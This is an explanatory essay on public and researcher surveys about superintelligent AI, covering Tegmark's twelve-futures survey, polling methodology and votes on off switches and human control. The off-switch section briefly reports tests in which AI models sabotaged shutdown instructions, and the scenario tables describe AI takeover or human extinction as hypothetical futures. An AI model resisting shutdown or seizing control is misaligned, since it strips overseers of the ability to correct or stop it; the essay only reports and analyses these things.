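# What People and AI Researchers Want from a Long-Run Future with Superintelligent AI

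## What these surveys ask, and how to read them

Surveys about superintelligent AI ask the public, and sometimes AI researchers, what they want from a future in which machines far exceed human ability. The central question is what lasting relationship people would choose to have with such AI if it could be built. Humans might rule it, be ruled by it, share a society with it, be replaced by it, or decide never to build it. Few pollsters ask this directly. Most ask about more immediate issues, such as whether companies should slow down or how likely a disaster is, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

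Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some polls call it "superhuman AI", and pollsters describe it to respondents in different ways. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) described it as general intelligence far beyond human level. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll by the American public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, gave respondents a list of examples, including planning that outmanoeuvres human organisations and AI that improves itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a year later the firm shortened its description to AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Appendix B*, the questionnaire for a 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), instead uses "high-level machine intelligence", which does almost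 all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. A machine could do that and still fall well short of the best humans, so answers about it are only a rough guide to views on superintelligence.

A long-run arrangement is a lasting settlement of who holds power, who exists and who owns what, once superintelligence exists or people have ruled it out. The definition covers a permanent ban because someone would have to enforce it, as a human surveillance state does in one of the twelve futures in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). Under final human control, humans keep the last word over AI systems, including the power to shut them down. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Standing is the right to have one's preferences counted in a collective decision, and it is at issue here because a long-run arrangement would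 also bind people who never answered a survey.

### Three kinds of question

An outcome preference is a view on which long-run arrangement would be best. Tegmark's survey has a clear example of a question about outcome preferences: "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" Because the question starts with "if", respondents can answer it without judging whether superintelligence is likely or whether anyone ought to build it.

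A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do now, such as pause, regulate or ban AI. For example, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, asked voters whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it.

A forecast is a view on what will happen, whether or not the person wants it. Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll asked for a forecast of how much control humans would keep over superintelligent AI if companies built it. Tegmark's question was on a similar subject, but it was about what should happen.

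A voter might expect AI systems to end up running the world, hate the idea of living under them, and still support her country's effort to build them. These views are consistent, since she may think a rival state will build superintelligence whatever her country does, and prefer to see it built under her own country's safeguards. Her forecast is AI rule, her outcome preference is human rule, and her policy preference is to go ahead with development. A pollster who asked about only one of these could report her as a pessimist, a defender of humanity or a supporter of the AI industry, depending on the question.

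Real respondents also don't always oppose what they expect to be harmful. In GovAI's 2018 survey of 2,000 people, 693 expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad for humanity in the long run, but only 554 opposed developing it. So at least 139 people expected harm and did not oppose the work. The true number is probably higher, because some opponents may have expected a good or neutral result. We can't tell from the totals how many of the 139 actively supported development. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter on these questions, reports that 31% supported development, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% were unsure.

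Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll asked voters for both a forecast and a policy preference. Mousicos reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and that 58% opposed companies building it. These are separate findings, and the totals don't show how many voters held both views. That share could be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

Voters may think an extreme outcome is likely without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine *The Argument* in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. People can also expect an outcome that few of them support. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarizes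 the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, in which about half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, but only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

Policy answers are also a poor guide to outcome preferences because several outcomes fit the same policy. Someone who says superintelligence should wait until it is controllable may want humans in charge for ever, may hope for a shared society later, or may want no superintelligence at all and have picked the strictest option on offer. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten American adults wanted their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The question was about the present US government's priorities, so the result shows a policy preference, not necessarily support for permanent human rule.

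When a survey makes respondents choose between stated options, the result also depends on which options the pollster pairs. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for an identically worded ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with them. This could happen without anyone being confused, because a person who likes regulated data centres best and unregulated ones least would choose the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second. This differs from a framing effect, where answers change because the same matter is described differently, and from a non-attitude, an answer given on the spot by someone who held no view beforehand.

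### Who answers

For a probability sample, pollsters draw respondents at random from a list that covers the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how this works at the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC draws households at random from a list covering about 97% of American households and invites them to join a standing panel, then draws a fresh random sample of panel members for each poll. In July 2026 the recruitment rate was 24.9% and 29.7% of the invited members finished the survey, which multiply to a response rate of 7.4%. Pollsters therefore know each person's chance of being invited, but not the chance that they will accept.

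An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, so any given person's chance of being included is unknown. Recruiters find them through advertisements, websites that offer rewards and panels that anyone may join. The AI Policy Institute got its respondents from web panels of this kind. Tegmark's survey was even more open, since any visitor to the web page could take it. It is unclear whether the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll used an opt-in sample. The firm reported that it selected all respondents at random and reached them by text message and through a panel, but its methodology note does not name the list or panel it used.

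Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If people over 65 are 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample, each of them counts double. The AI Policy Institute weighted on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. AP-NORC used nearly the same traits, plus region. The two polls differ mainly in how they recruited respondents.

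### The margin of error

If a pollster draws *n* people at random and half of them give some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.25/*n*)

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the largest possible product of a share and the share that remains, so the formula gives the widest margin for any percentage in the poll. The 1.96 is used because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. If the pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin of the population's true figure. The formula gives ±2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people and ±3.1 for 1,007.

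The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 people and reported a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points, compared with about ±3.09 for a simple random sample of that size. Weighting could explain the difference. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer answers and varies more from sample to sample. For example, if half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the result is only about as precise as one from 800 equally weighted respondents. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, which NORC defines as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. In the example, it is 1,000/800, or 1.25. Because the margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, the institute's implied design effect is (4.2/3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85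 gives an effective sample size of about 545.

The same arithmetic works for other polls, with some slack because pollsters round their margins.

| Poll | Respondents | Plain formula | Reported margin | Implied design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.00 | 2,000 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | about 545 |
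| AP-NORC, July 2026 | 1,165 | ±2.9 | ±3.7 | 1.66 | about 700 |
| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | 1.87 | about 1,140 |

The 2025 poll is the exception because Bryson Gillette weighted its sample but reported the margin of error from the plain formula, which doesn't account for the precision lost by weighting. With a design effect like the AI Policy Institute's, its margin would be about ±3.0 points. Margins for subgroups are wider in every poll. In AP-NORC's July poll, they were 5.4 points for Democrats and 8.2 for independents.

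The margin of error doesn't measure bias. Its formula covers only the chance variation from random sampling, and opt-in samples aren't drawn at random. Suppose 50% of a population favours some arrangement, but 60% of the people who join web panels do. A poll of 1,000 panel members will find about 60%, give or take 3 points. A poll of 100,000 will narrow that margin to 0.3 points, but its result will still be about 10 points too high.

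Weighting helps only to the extent that the chosen traits explain how respondents differ from the population. People who fill in questionnaires for rewards may use AI more than others of the same age, education and vote, and weighting on those traits will not correct for that. OPRE (2024), a brief from a US government research office, says that a more elaborate method, which estimates each person's probability of taking part, also relies on strong assumptions because the true probability cannot be known.

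Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a 2021 test of the size of this bias. Pew put the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples of about 5,000 people each, weighted all six in the same way and compared the results with 28 official benchmarks. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The plain margin-of-error formula gives ±1.4 points for 5,000 people, so the average opt-in error was about four times that margin. Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who tend to answer yes whatever the question. The probability panels did worse than the opt-in samples on turnout at the 2020 election, which they overstated by 8 or 9 points.

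Pew could check its answers against government records of smoking and voting. No record exists of what people really want from superintelligence, so the size of the bias on that subject is unknown. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute tested its method by paying the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were close. This is some reassurance about careless or fraudulent answers, but weaker evidence against bias, because YouGov also relies mainly on an opt-in panel and the two could err in the same direction.

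Pollsters have not agreed on what to print beside such numbers. AAPOR (2016), guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, listed the plain formula among four common ways of stating precision for nonrandom samples. The pollster Gary Langer (2026) reminded the association's conference that the association had also called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows pollsters to give a measure of precision for an opt-in poll, such as "±4.2 points", only with a detailed account of the model behind it and of how they checked its assumptions.

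### How the subject arose

Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* described a set of possible futures, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, invited the public to choose among them online. It posted the answers of the first 14,866 participants, all volunteers, about which future they preferred. The next year, GovAI surveyed a sample weighted to match American adults and asked instead about their forecasts and their support for AI development.

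Later surveys covered a wider range of topics. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* draws on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which covered bans, catastrophic risk, and the welfare of AI systems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared AI researchers' answers with the public's on the same questions, including whether developers should ever build AI that has experiences.

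In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Bryson Gillette poll alongside a public statement it had organised against superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Seven years earlier, GovAI had asked 2,000 Americans about something close to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level). The institute's belief that its poll was the first large public survey of American attitudes to AGI and superintelligence is therefore debatable. The institute was also campaigning on the subject of the poll, which shows why AAPOR's code requires pollsters to name their sponsors.

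By 2026, mainstream pollsters had taken up the subject. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AP-NORC's survey and Bryson Gillette's second poll all came out in the weeks before the November midterm elections. Their questions were about policy, worries and forecasts. The data on which outcomes people prefer still comes from Tegmark's volunteers or from academic studies.

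## The Future of Life Institute's survey of twelve futures

On 15 August 2017 Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, opened an online survey to accompany his new book, *Life 3.0*. Tegmark argued that people should ask what they want to happen and then try to create it, instead of asking what will happen as if the future were already fixed. Most of his questions are therefore about which outcomes people prefer.

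### Who took part

Anyone could take the survey on the institute's website, which offered the page in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Russian. Tegmark wanted to hear from as many people as possible. He posted the answers of the first 14,866 participants and promised regular updates, so that number is a running count and may date from well after the launch.

Many of these people probably came to the survey through the book, which Tegmark's page also invited them to order. Diana (2018) discovered the institute while reading *Life 3.0* and linked to the survey in his blog post *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence*. The survey was still open then, ten months after its launch. A blog at NTU, a university in Singapore, mentioned the survey right after telling readers that Stephen Hawking and others had raised the possibility of advanced robots ending human civilisation.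 Its readers may therefore have approached the question of whether they want superintelligence in a different mood from visitors from other sites.

People who read a popular science book about superintelligence aren't typical of any country's population. They may be keener on technology than most people, or more worried about it after reading what could go wrong, so it's hard to tell which way the sample is biased. Tegmark's text doesn't give the participants' ages, countries or education, so outsiders can't weight the answers. The large number of participants doesn't make up for this, because they chose to take part.

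Participants could also see which future was ahead before they answered, because Tegmark put the running results on the same page as the link to the survey. Some people choose an option because it is popular, while others might choose a neglected one to help it. Pollsters normally avoid both problems by withholding the results until everyone has answered.

### The questions and the recorded results

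The institute published the results as charts, with no percentages in the text. Tegmark described some findings in a 2018 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He attributed them to a recent opinion poll that he didn't name, but the topics match those of the 2017 survey. The talk contains no percentages either, so readers can't get the full breakdown from it or the institute's text, including the share of participants who chose each of the twelve futures.

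| What Tegmark asked | What the question measures | Result he described in the talk |
|---|---|---|
| When, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks | Forecast | None |
| Whether that will be a good thing | Forecast | None |
| Whether the participant wants superintelligence | Outcome preference | Most said yes |
| Who should control superintelligence if it arrives | Outcome preference | Much less agreement; some wanted machines alone in charge |
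| Whether a personal AI helper should be conscious | Outcome preference | None |
| What a future civilisation should strive for | Outcome preference | None |
| Whether life should spread into the cosmos | Outcome preference | Yes, with more agreement than on any other subject |
| Which of twelve futures is the ideal society | Outcome preference | Probably the basis for his remark about "total disagreement" on the role of humans |

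We know only that more than half of the participants wanted superintelligence, not on what terms they wanted it. Tegmark introduced the question by suggesting that machine intelligence could improve on everything people love about civilisation, and then mentioned the worry that superintelligent machines would end up controlling us. He asked separately who should be in control. A participant who assumed that humans would be in charge could say yes to superintelligence but reject it if the only kind available would rule them. The majority in favour is therefore compatible with the disagreement about control, and it may have included people who would have opposed each other's plans.

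Respondents may have agreed about space partly because they understood "life" differently. In Amara's transcript of his talk, Tegmark used "Life 3.0" for something that can redesign both its software and its hardware, which could include advanced AI. A reader of the book could say yes to life spreading into the cosmos while picturing machines, and someone new to the subject could give the same answer while picturing human settlers.

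In the question about a personal helper, Tegmark contrasted a conscious helper with a "zombie" that could at best pretend to be conscious, which makes the second kind sound unattractive. The question also covers only an assistant that the participant would own or use. Someone might want an assistant without experiences, to avoid the moral trouble of owning a conscious one, and still welcome conscious AI elsewhere in society.

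### The twelve futures

For the last question, Tegmark pointed people to Conn's short summary of the futures, and to chapter 5 of the book for more detail. The table below codes Conn's descriptions, most of which are one sentence long, on five features. "Not stated" means her description doesn't settle the point, and "implied" means it suggests an answer without stating one.

| Future | Does superintelligence exist? | Who holds power? | Do humans survive? | Do humans know who rules? | How do people hold property? |
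|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Under property rights |
| Benevolent Dictator | Yes | AI | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Egalitarian Utopia | None mentioned | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | No property; guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | AI, but only to block other superintelligences | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Protector God | Yes | AI, in hiding | Yes | Many don't | Not stated |
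| Enslaved God | Yes, in confinement | The humans who control the AI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conquerors | Yes | AI | No | No humans left | No humans left |
| Descendants | Implied | AI | No, after a "graceful exit" | Implied, until they die out | No humans left |
| Zookeeper | Yes | AI | Some do | Implied | Not stated |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
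| Reversion | No | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | No | No humans left | No humans left |

Conn describes who owns what in only two of the nine futures in which humans survive. This omission matters most for Enslaved God, because people who picked that future may have had quite different owners in mind. Tegmark said in his talk that a confined superintelligence would create wealth "for whoever controls it", which could mean an elected government or one company's founders.

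The descriptions have also changed as they spread. In May 2026 TheBlaze, a conservative American media company, reported that one of its hosts had read out the twelve futures, and credited them to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tegmark works. In the host's version of the Libertarian Utopia, AI doesn't interfere with humans and the two live in separate zones. In his Egalitarian Utopia, ownership is obsolete because robots produce everything people need. Conn mentions neither the zones nor the robots. Someone who would enjoy having superintelligent neighbours might not want to live in a human zone, so the result of even a well-run vote would depend on which version people had read.

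### What a choice from this menu can reveal

If Tegmark's description in the talk is accurate, the survey shows that people interested in superintelligence wanted incompatible futures, even though many of them had probably read the same book. It doesn't show that the general public is equally divided. The public could be more united, for example in not wanting superintelligence at all.

The survey's options would have made it hard to express opposition to superintelligence. People who wanted no superintelligence could choose a police state in 1984, an Amish-style society in Reversion or extinction in Self-destruction. Egalitarian Utopia apparently has no superintelligence either, but Conn doesn't explain what stops anyone from building it. None of the twelve futures is a free, technologically advanced society that has agreed not to build superintelligence and enforces the agreement by ordinary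 means, such as inspections. Low support for 1984 and Reversion would therefore be weak evidence that few participants opposed superintelligence, since they may have objected only to the surveillance and to farming by hand.

Supporters of final human control had a similar difficulty. Eight of the twelve futures contain or imply superintelligence, but humans control it only in Enslaved God, so participants who wanted that control had to vote for an option that called it slavery. In Amara's transcript, Tegmark mentions possible moral qualms about "enslaving superior minds" and the danger that the AI would break out. A person who thinks of AI as a tool wouldn't accept that controlling it is slavery.

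The survey also doesn't list the future that Tegmark recommended in the talk as a separate option. He hoped for AI that nobody enslaves and that treats people well because its values match theirs. It could build many kinds of society, including pious and hedonistic ones, and let people choose where to live. Benevolent Dictator and Protector God come closest, but the AI in Benevolent Dictator enforces strict rules on everybody, and the one in Protector God hides from the people it looks after.

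The vote wouldn't show why people chose a future, even if it was the one they wanted. Libertarian Utopia differs from Egalitarian Utopia both in how people hold property and in whether superintelligence exists. If Egalitarian Utopia got more votes, its supporters might have disliked inequality, or they might have disliked superintelligence. Comparing Benevolent Dictator with Protector God wouldn't isolate whether people mind being ruled without knowing it. A well-meaning AI holds power in both, but in Conn's descriptions the dictator also enforces strict rules, while the protector intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own destiny. A preference for the protector could simply be a dislike of strict rules. Researchers could separate these reasons by describing each future as a list of features, varying the features at random, and comparing answers to futures that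 differ only in, say, who owns the machines.

Conquerors and Descendants are the clearest pair to compare because AI replaces humanity in both, but they differ in how it does so and how people feel about it. A vote for Descendants doesn't necessarily show support for successionism, since Conn describes the humans in that future as feeling like proud parents of a brilliant child. A participant may have approved of an ending that everyone was happy with, without wanting AI to replace people who objected. Tegmark raised this problem in his talk when he asked whether people who don't want human extinction should have a say too.

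Several other descriptions also specify how the inhabitants feel. Most people under the Benevolent Dictator think its rule is a good thing, while the Zookeeper's humans "lament their fate". AI rules the surviving humans in both scenarios, so a participant who picks the dictator over the zookeeper has mainly picked contentment over misery. The description assumes that people would be content under AI rule, which is the very thing we'd like to find out. The names "Utopia" and "1984" add to the effect by implying a judgment, and "god" may attract or repel people for reasons unrelated to AI. Experiments can measure how much labels change answers, but Tegmark gave no sign of having tried other names.

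Conquerors and Self-destruction are plainly disasters, and most people would probably say the same of Zookeeper and 1984. These four futures belong in a book about what might happen, but almost nobody would call them ideal, so participants asked about the best society were effectively choosing among about eight options rather than twelve. Supporters of a kindly AI ruler could also have split their votes between Benevolent Dictator and Protector God, making each option look less popular than the idea behind both.

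The disaster scenarios might have served as a rough check on the quality of the answers, because votes for Conquerors would come from people who were joking or clicking without reading, and perhaps from a few who sincerely want humanity gone. It is also unclear whether the participants who wanted machines alone in charge meant it. Tegmark found them amusing, but he also said that some of his colleagues would accept human extinction if AI were a worthy successor, so some of these answers were probably serious.

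### Later surveys of whole futures

Few later surveys have given people a menu of complete futures and asked them to choose one. The closest recent example is a poll by Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, of slightly more than 2,000 adults. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that the firm asked about futures that AI companies describe as success. It seems to have asked for a view on each future separately, without making people choose between them:

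| Question, as Teslo reports it | Result |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% opposed, 20% in favour, 15% unsure |
| A future run by AI | 67% viewed it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% rejected it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% wanted none to exist |

These are outcome preferences, and they have an advantage over Tegmark's because respondents could reject every future they disliked. Opponents of superintelligence didn't have to choose an Orwellian future to register their opposition. The figures also suggest that disliking AI rule is different from wanting no superintelligence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI but didn't ask for a world without superintelligent agents. Some of them may want superintelligence under human control, the option that Tegmark's survey tied to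 slavery.

Asking about each future separately has its own weakness, because people can reject them all. The poll doesn't show which future the 65% who opposed a world without work would choose if they had to, or what they'd give up to keep their jobs. The results are also sensitive to small differences between questions. A future run by AI and a world run by superintelligent AI sound almost the same, but the share of negative answers differs by 8 points.

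Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting even AI that has gone right. She thinks they sense that such a world would slowly strip people of control and of the leverage their labour now gives them, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Her reading is plausible, but the percentages don't test it. People might oppose a world without work because they fear poverty, because they like their jobs, or because they don't believe anyone would share the proceeds with them, and only the last of these reasons is clearly about power.

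Another Blue Rose poll, described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, deals more directly with sharing. The firm asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work, and asked what they would want in that world, including who should own the machines. Ramamurti's main conclusion is that Americans think the gains should be broadly and equally shared. Like Tegmark's survey, the poll measures which outcomes people prefer, but its design is nearly the opposite. Blue Rose fixed one feature of the future and asked about the others, which kept opinions about ownership separate from opinions about whether superintelligence should exist. It would be useful to know how many people who oppose a world without work would accept one with the ownership they prefer.

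Blue Rose isn't neutral in American politics. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes an earlier Blue Rose report on AI and the cost of living as a Democratic Party messaging document. It cites the report's last slide, about AI rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". That criticism is about a different report, and a firm with a political purpose can still count answers correctly. But a firm that looks for effective messages has a reason to choose questions that provoke strong reactions, so it would help if another pollster repeated the questions about futures.

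Other projects have presented whole futures without asking people which they prefer. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, published two detailed scenarios. In one, society gets many of the benefits of advanced AI from controllable tools with limited ability to act on their own. In the other, progress comes from decentralised and mainly defensive technology. The institute asked readers to forecast milestones in each scenario and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Tegmark's menu lacked an advanced society without superintelligence. The tool scenario is close to that, so a survey that included it could be revealing. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, an online survey about governing the arrival of human-level AI, collected participants' answers and comments, but its organisers stressed that it was not an opinion poll. The Future of Life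 Institute had turned mainly to policy questions by its 2025 poll.

### Has opinion changed since 2017?

Recent polls asked different questions about superintelligence from the one on which Tegmark found a majority in favour, so they don't show that people have since turned against it. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) includes a Blue Rose question that asked 8,559 people, recruited through web panels, to predict the effect of AI becoming more intelligent than humans. 69% thought it would be mostly harmful to people and 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. The same slides report that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, so the prediction doesn't reflect general gloom about AI. The poll that Mousicos describes asked about policy, and 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Someone could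 hold both of these views and still want superintelligence to exist one day, built more slowly or by somebody else.

The samples differ as much as the questions do. The best check on Tegmark's result is GovAI's 2018 survey, conducted a year after his opened, in which only 31% of Americans supported developing high-level machine intelligence. The comparison is inexact because GovAI's question was about a less capable machine and allowed a neutral answer. Even so, much of the apparent change since 2017 may come from comparing volunteers, many of them probably readers of *Life 3.0*, with samples built to resemble the public.

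## Polls on whether humans should keep final control

Large majorities tell pollsters that humans should stay in control of AI. But pollsters have used "control" to mean at least four things: an off switch, proof before developers build an AI that they can control it, a government's duty to keep AI under control, and human involvement in particular decisions. Someone can want one of these without the others. For example, a bank might let software decide every loan and still be able to turn it off.

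Most of the results below show what policies people want now, not whether they want humans to keep control permanently. All but one of the studies used American samples.

### An off switch

According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters agreed in June 2026 that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", while 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 83% of 1,004 likely voters polled in February agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly, including 69% who agreed strongly. Both polls used web panels and measured policy preferences.

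The AI Policy Institute points out that its statement didn't specify how a switch would work. Its report describes three options: governments could restrict the specialised chips that powerful AI needs, the company that runs a model could cut off access to it, or somebody could disconnect a data centre from its power supply and network. Each option would give different people control of the switch, so the 86% support for a switch doesn't measure support for any particular person controlling it.

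A guarantee would also be hard to provide. The institute cites tests in which AI models sabotaged instructions to shut down, and says researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem. Many voters may not know this. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, just under half of respondents correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Voters who picture pulling out a plug are agreeing to something they think is easy, and they might hesitate if the guarantee meant waiting decades for powerful AI.

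The institute's statement didn't include such a cost, but the Future of Life Institute included one when it asked people to choose between two options. The first was that AI must stay under human control, with a dependable off switch and people deciding what to delegate. The second was that AI should run more independently, because mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems. 77% preferred human control, 11% preferred independence and 12% weren't sure. Most people therefore still support control when told it has a cost, at least when the cost is as vague as slower progress.

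However, each option in that choice combined several positions. The option for human control also called for AI builders to be honest about what their products can do, which almost nobody would oppose. The option for independence proposed strong engineering and fast fixes as a different way to make AI safe. Neither option matched the view of someone who wanted AI to work independently but with an off switch.

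The format also matters for the AI Policy Institute's results, because all three of its control items, including two discussed below, were agree-or-disagree statements, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. The three results (86%, 84% and 82%) are so close that small differences in wording could account for their order.

### Proof of control before anyone builds it

The Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, which Bryson Gillette ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, has the most detailed questions about whether to build superintelligence. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The examples included scientific discoveries far beyond human researchers, solutions to centuries-old mathematical and philosophical problems, and better coordination of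 global shipping.

The description also told respondents that companies including Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build such AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. It said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. This summary is fairly balanced, but respondents who had never thought about superintelligence learned about its risks and benefits from the pollsters just before giving their opinion.

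Respondents then rated possible reasons for and against building it. The table gives the share who called each one a very or somewhat good reason.

| Reason to build superhuman AI | Good reason | Reason not to build it | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Creating abundance and ending scarcity | 66% | Possible extinction of humanity | 66% |
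| Competing with other countries | 59% | Replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | Concentrating power in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | Transforming human society and values | 61% |

A majority accepted each of these reasons, both for and against. These answers can be consistent, since a technology can have both large benefits and large risks. The risk ratings may be less reliable, because their scale ran awkwardly from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad". On this scale, 23% called possible human extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them probably thought extinction too unlikely to matter. Others may have meant that extinction would be very bad, in which case the firm counted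 them on the wrong side and the 66% who called it a good reason is too low.

Asked for their overall position, 64% of respondents said either that nobody should ever build superhuman AI or that developers should wait for confirmation that it is safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette classed this group as "not bought in", 16% as ambiguous, and another 16% as "bought in", meaning they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

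The 64% includes 30% who said never and about 34% who would wait for proof. Saying never is close to a preference about outcomes, because it rules out superintelligence whatever anyone later learns about its safety. Waiting for proof is a preference about policy, and it fits several long-run arrangements. The 34% would presumably let companies build superintelligence if they had that proof, so this poll doesn't show a majority for a world without it.

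Since 64% of the sample wanted to wait or never build superhuman AI and 67% called scientific progress a good reason to build it, at least 31% must have held both views. These people saw a benefit in the technology that they were willing to postpone or give up. Bryson Gillette also asked about "expert-level AI", which matches skilled human experts and can pursue complex goals by itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, 17% said it should never be built and 40% wanted to wait for proof. For superhuman AI, the share saying never was 13 points higher, and the share wanting to wait for proof was about 6 points lower.

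Three other polls asked about similar restrictions, with different conditions attached.

| Poll | Restriction | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Companies don't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, with strong public support | 69% |
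| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until there is confirmation that it is safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |
| Mousicos, on Bryson Gillette's poll of September 2026 | Companies don't build superintelligent AI (no condition stated) | 58% |

The differences come partly from who was answering and partly from the restrictions themselves. The 2025 sample represented all adults, while the others represented registered or likely voters. The AI Policy Institute's statement requires a demonstration of control but doesn't say who would judge it, so a voter who trusts companies to test their own products could agree with it. The February statement also requires agreement among scientists and strong public support, and it uses the word "prohibited". In that poll, 69% agreed with the statement, but only 45% agreed strongly, and 24% weren't sure. On the poll's other statements about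 keeping humans in charge, 13% to 18% weren't sure. The extra doubt may come from the word "superintelligence", which the statement didn't explain, or from the number of conditions.

People's expectations also affect what they mean when they ask for proof. Two voters could both agree that companies should wait for proof that they can control smarter-than-human AI, one because she expects the proof next year and the other because she thinks it will never come. The second voter has in effect chosen a permanent ban. Many voters who ask for proof may share her doubt, since 61% of the 1,000 registered voters in Mousicos's report expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI.

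### A government's duty to keep AI under control

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll used a probability sample of adults. Eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

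The lower ratings for innovation and China show that respondents weren't simply calling everything important. This makes the AP-NORC result stronger evidence than agreement with a single statement. But people could rate several goals highly without choosing between them, so we don't know how many would accept, for example, fewer jobs in return for more reliable control. The question also didn't define "under human control," so a respondent could have been thinking of killer robots, chatbots that give bad advice or companies that release products too early.

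The AI Policy Institute's statement about Congress has a different problem, which is that it combines a forecast with a policy preference. In the poll, 84% of voters agreed and 7% disagreed that losing control of increasingly powerful AI systems is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. A voter who thought the risk was small but still wanted Congress to look into it couldn't answer accurately.

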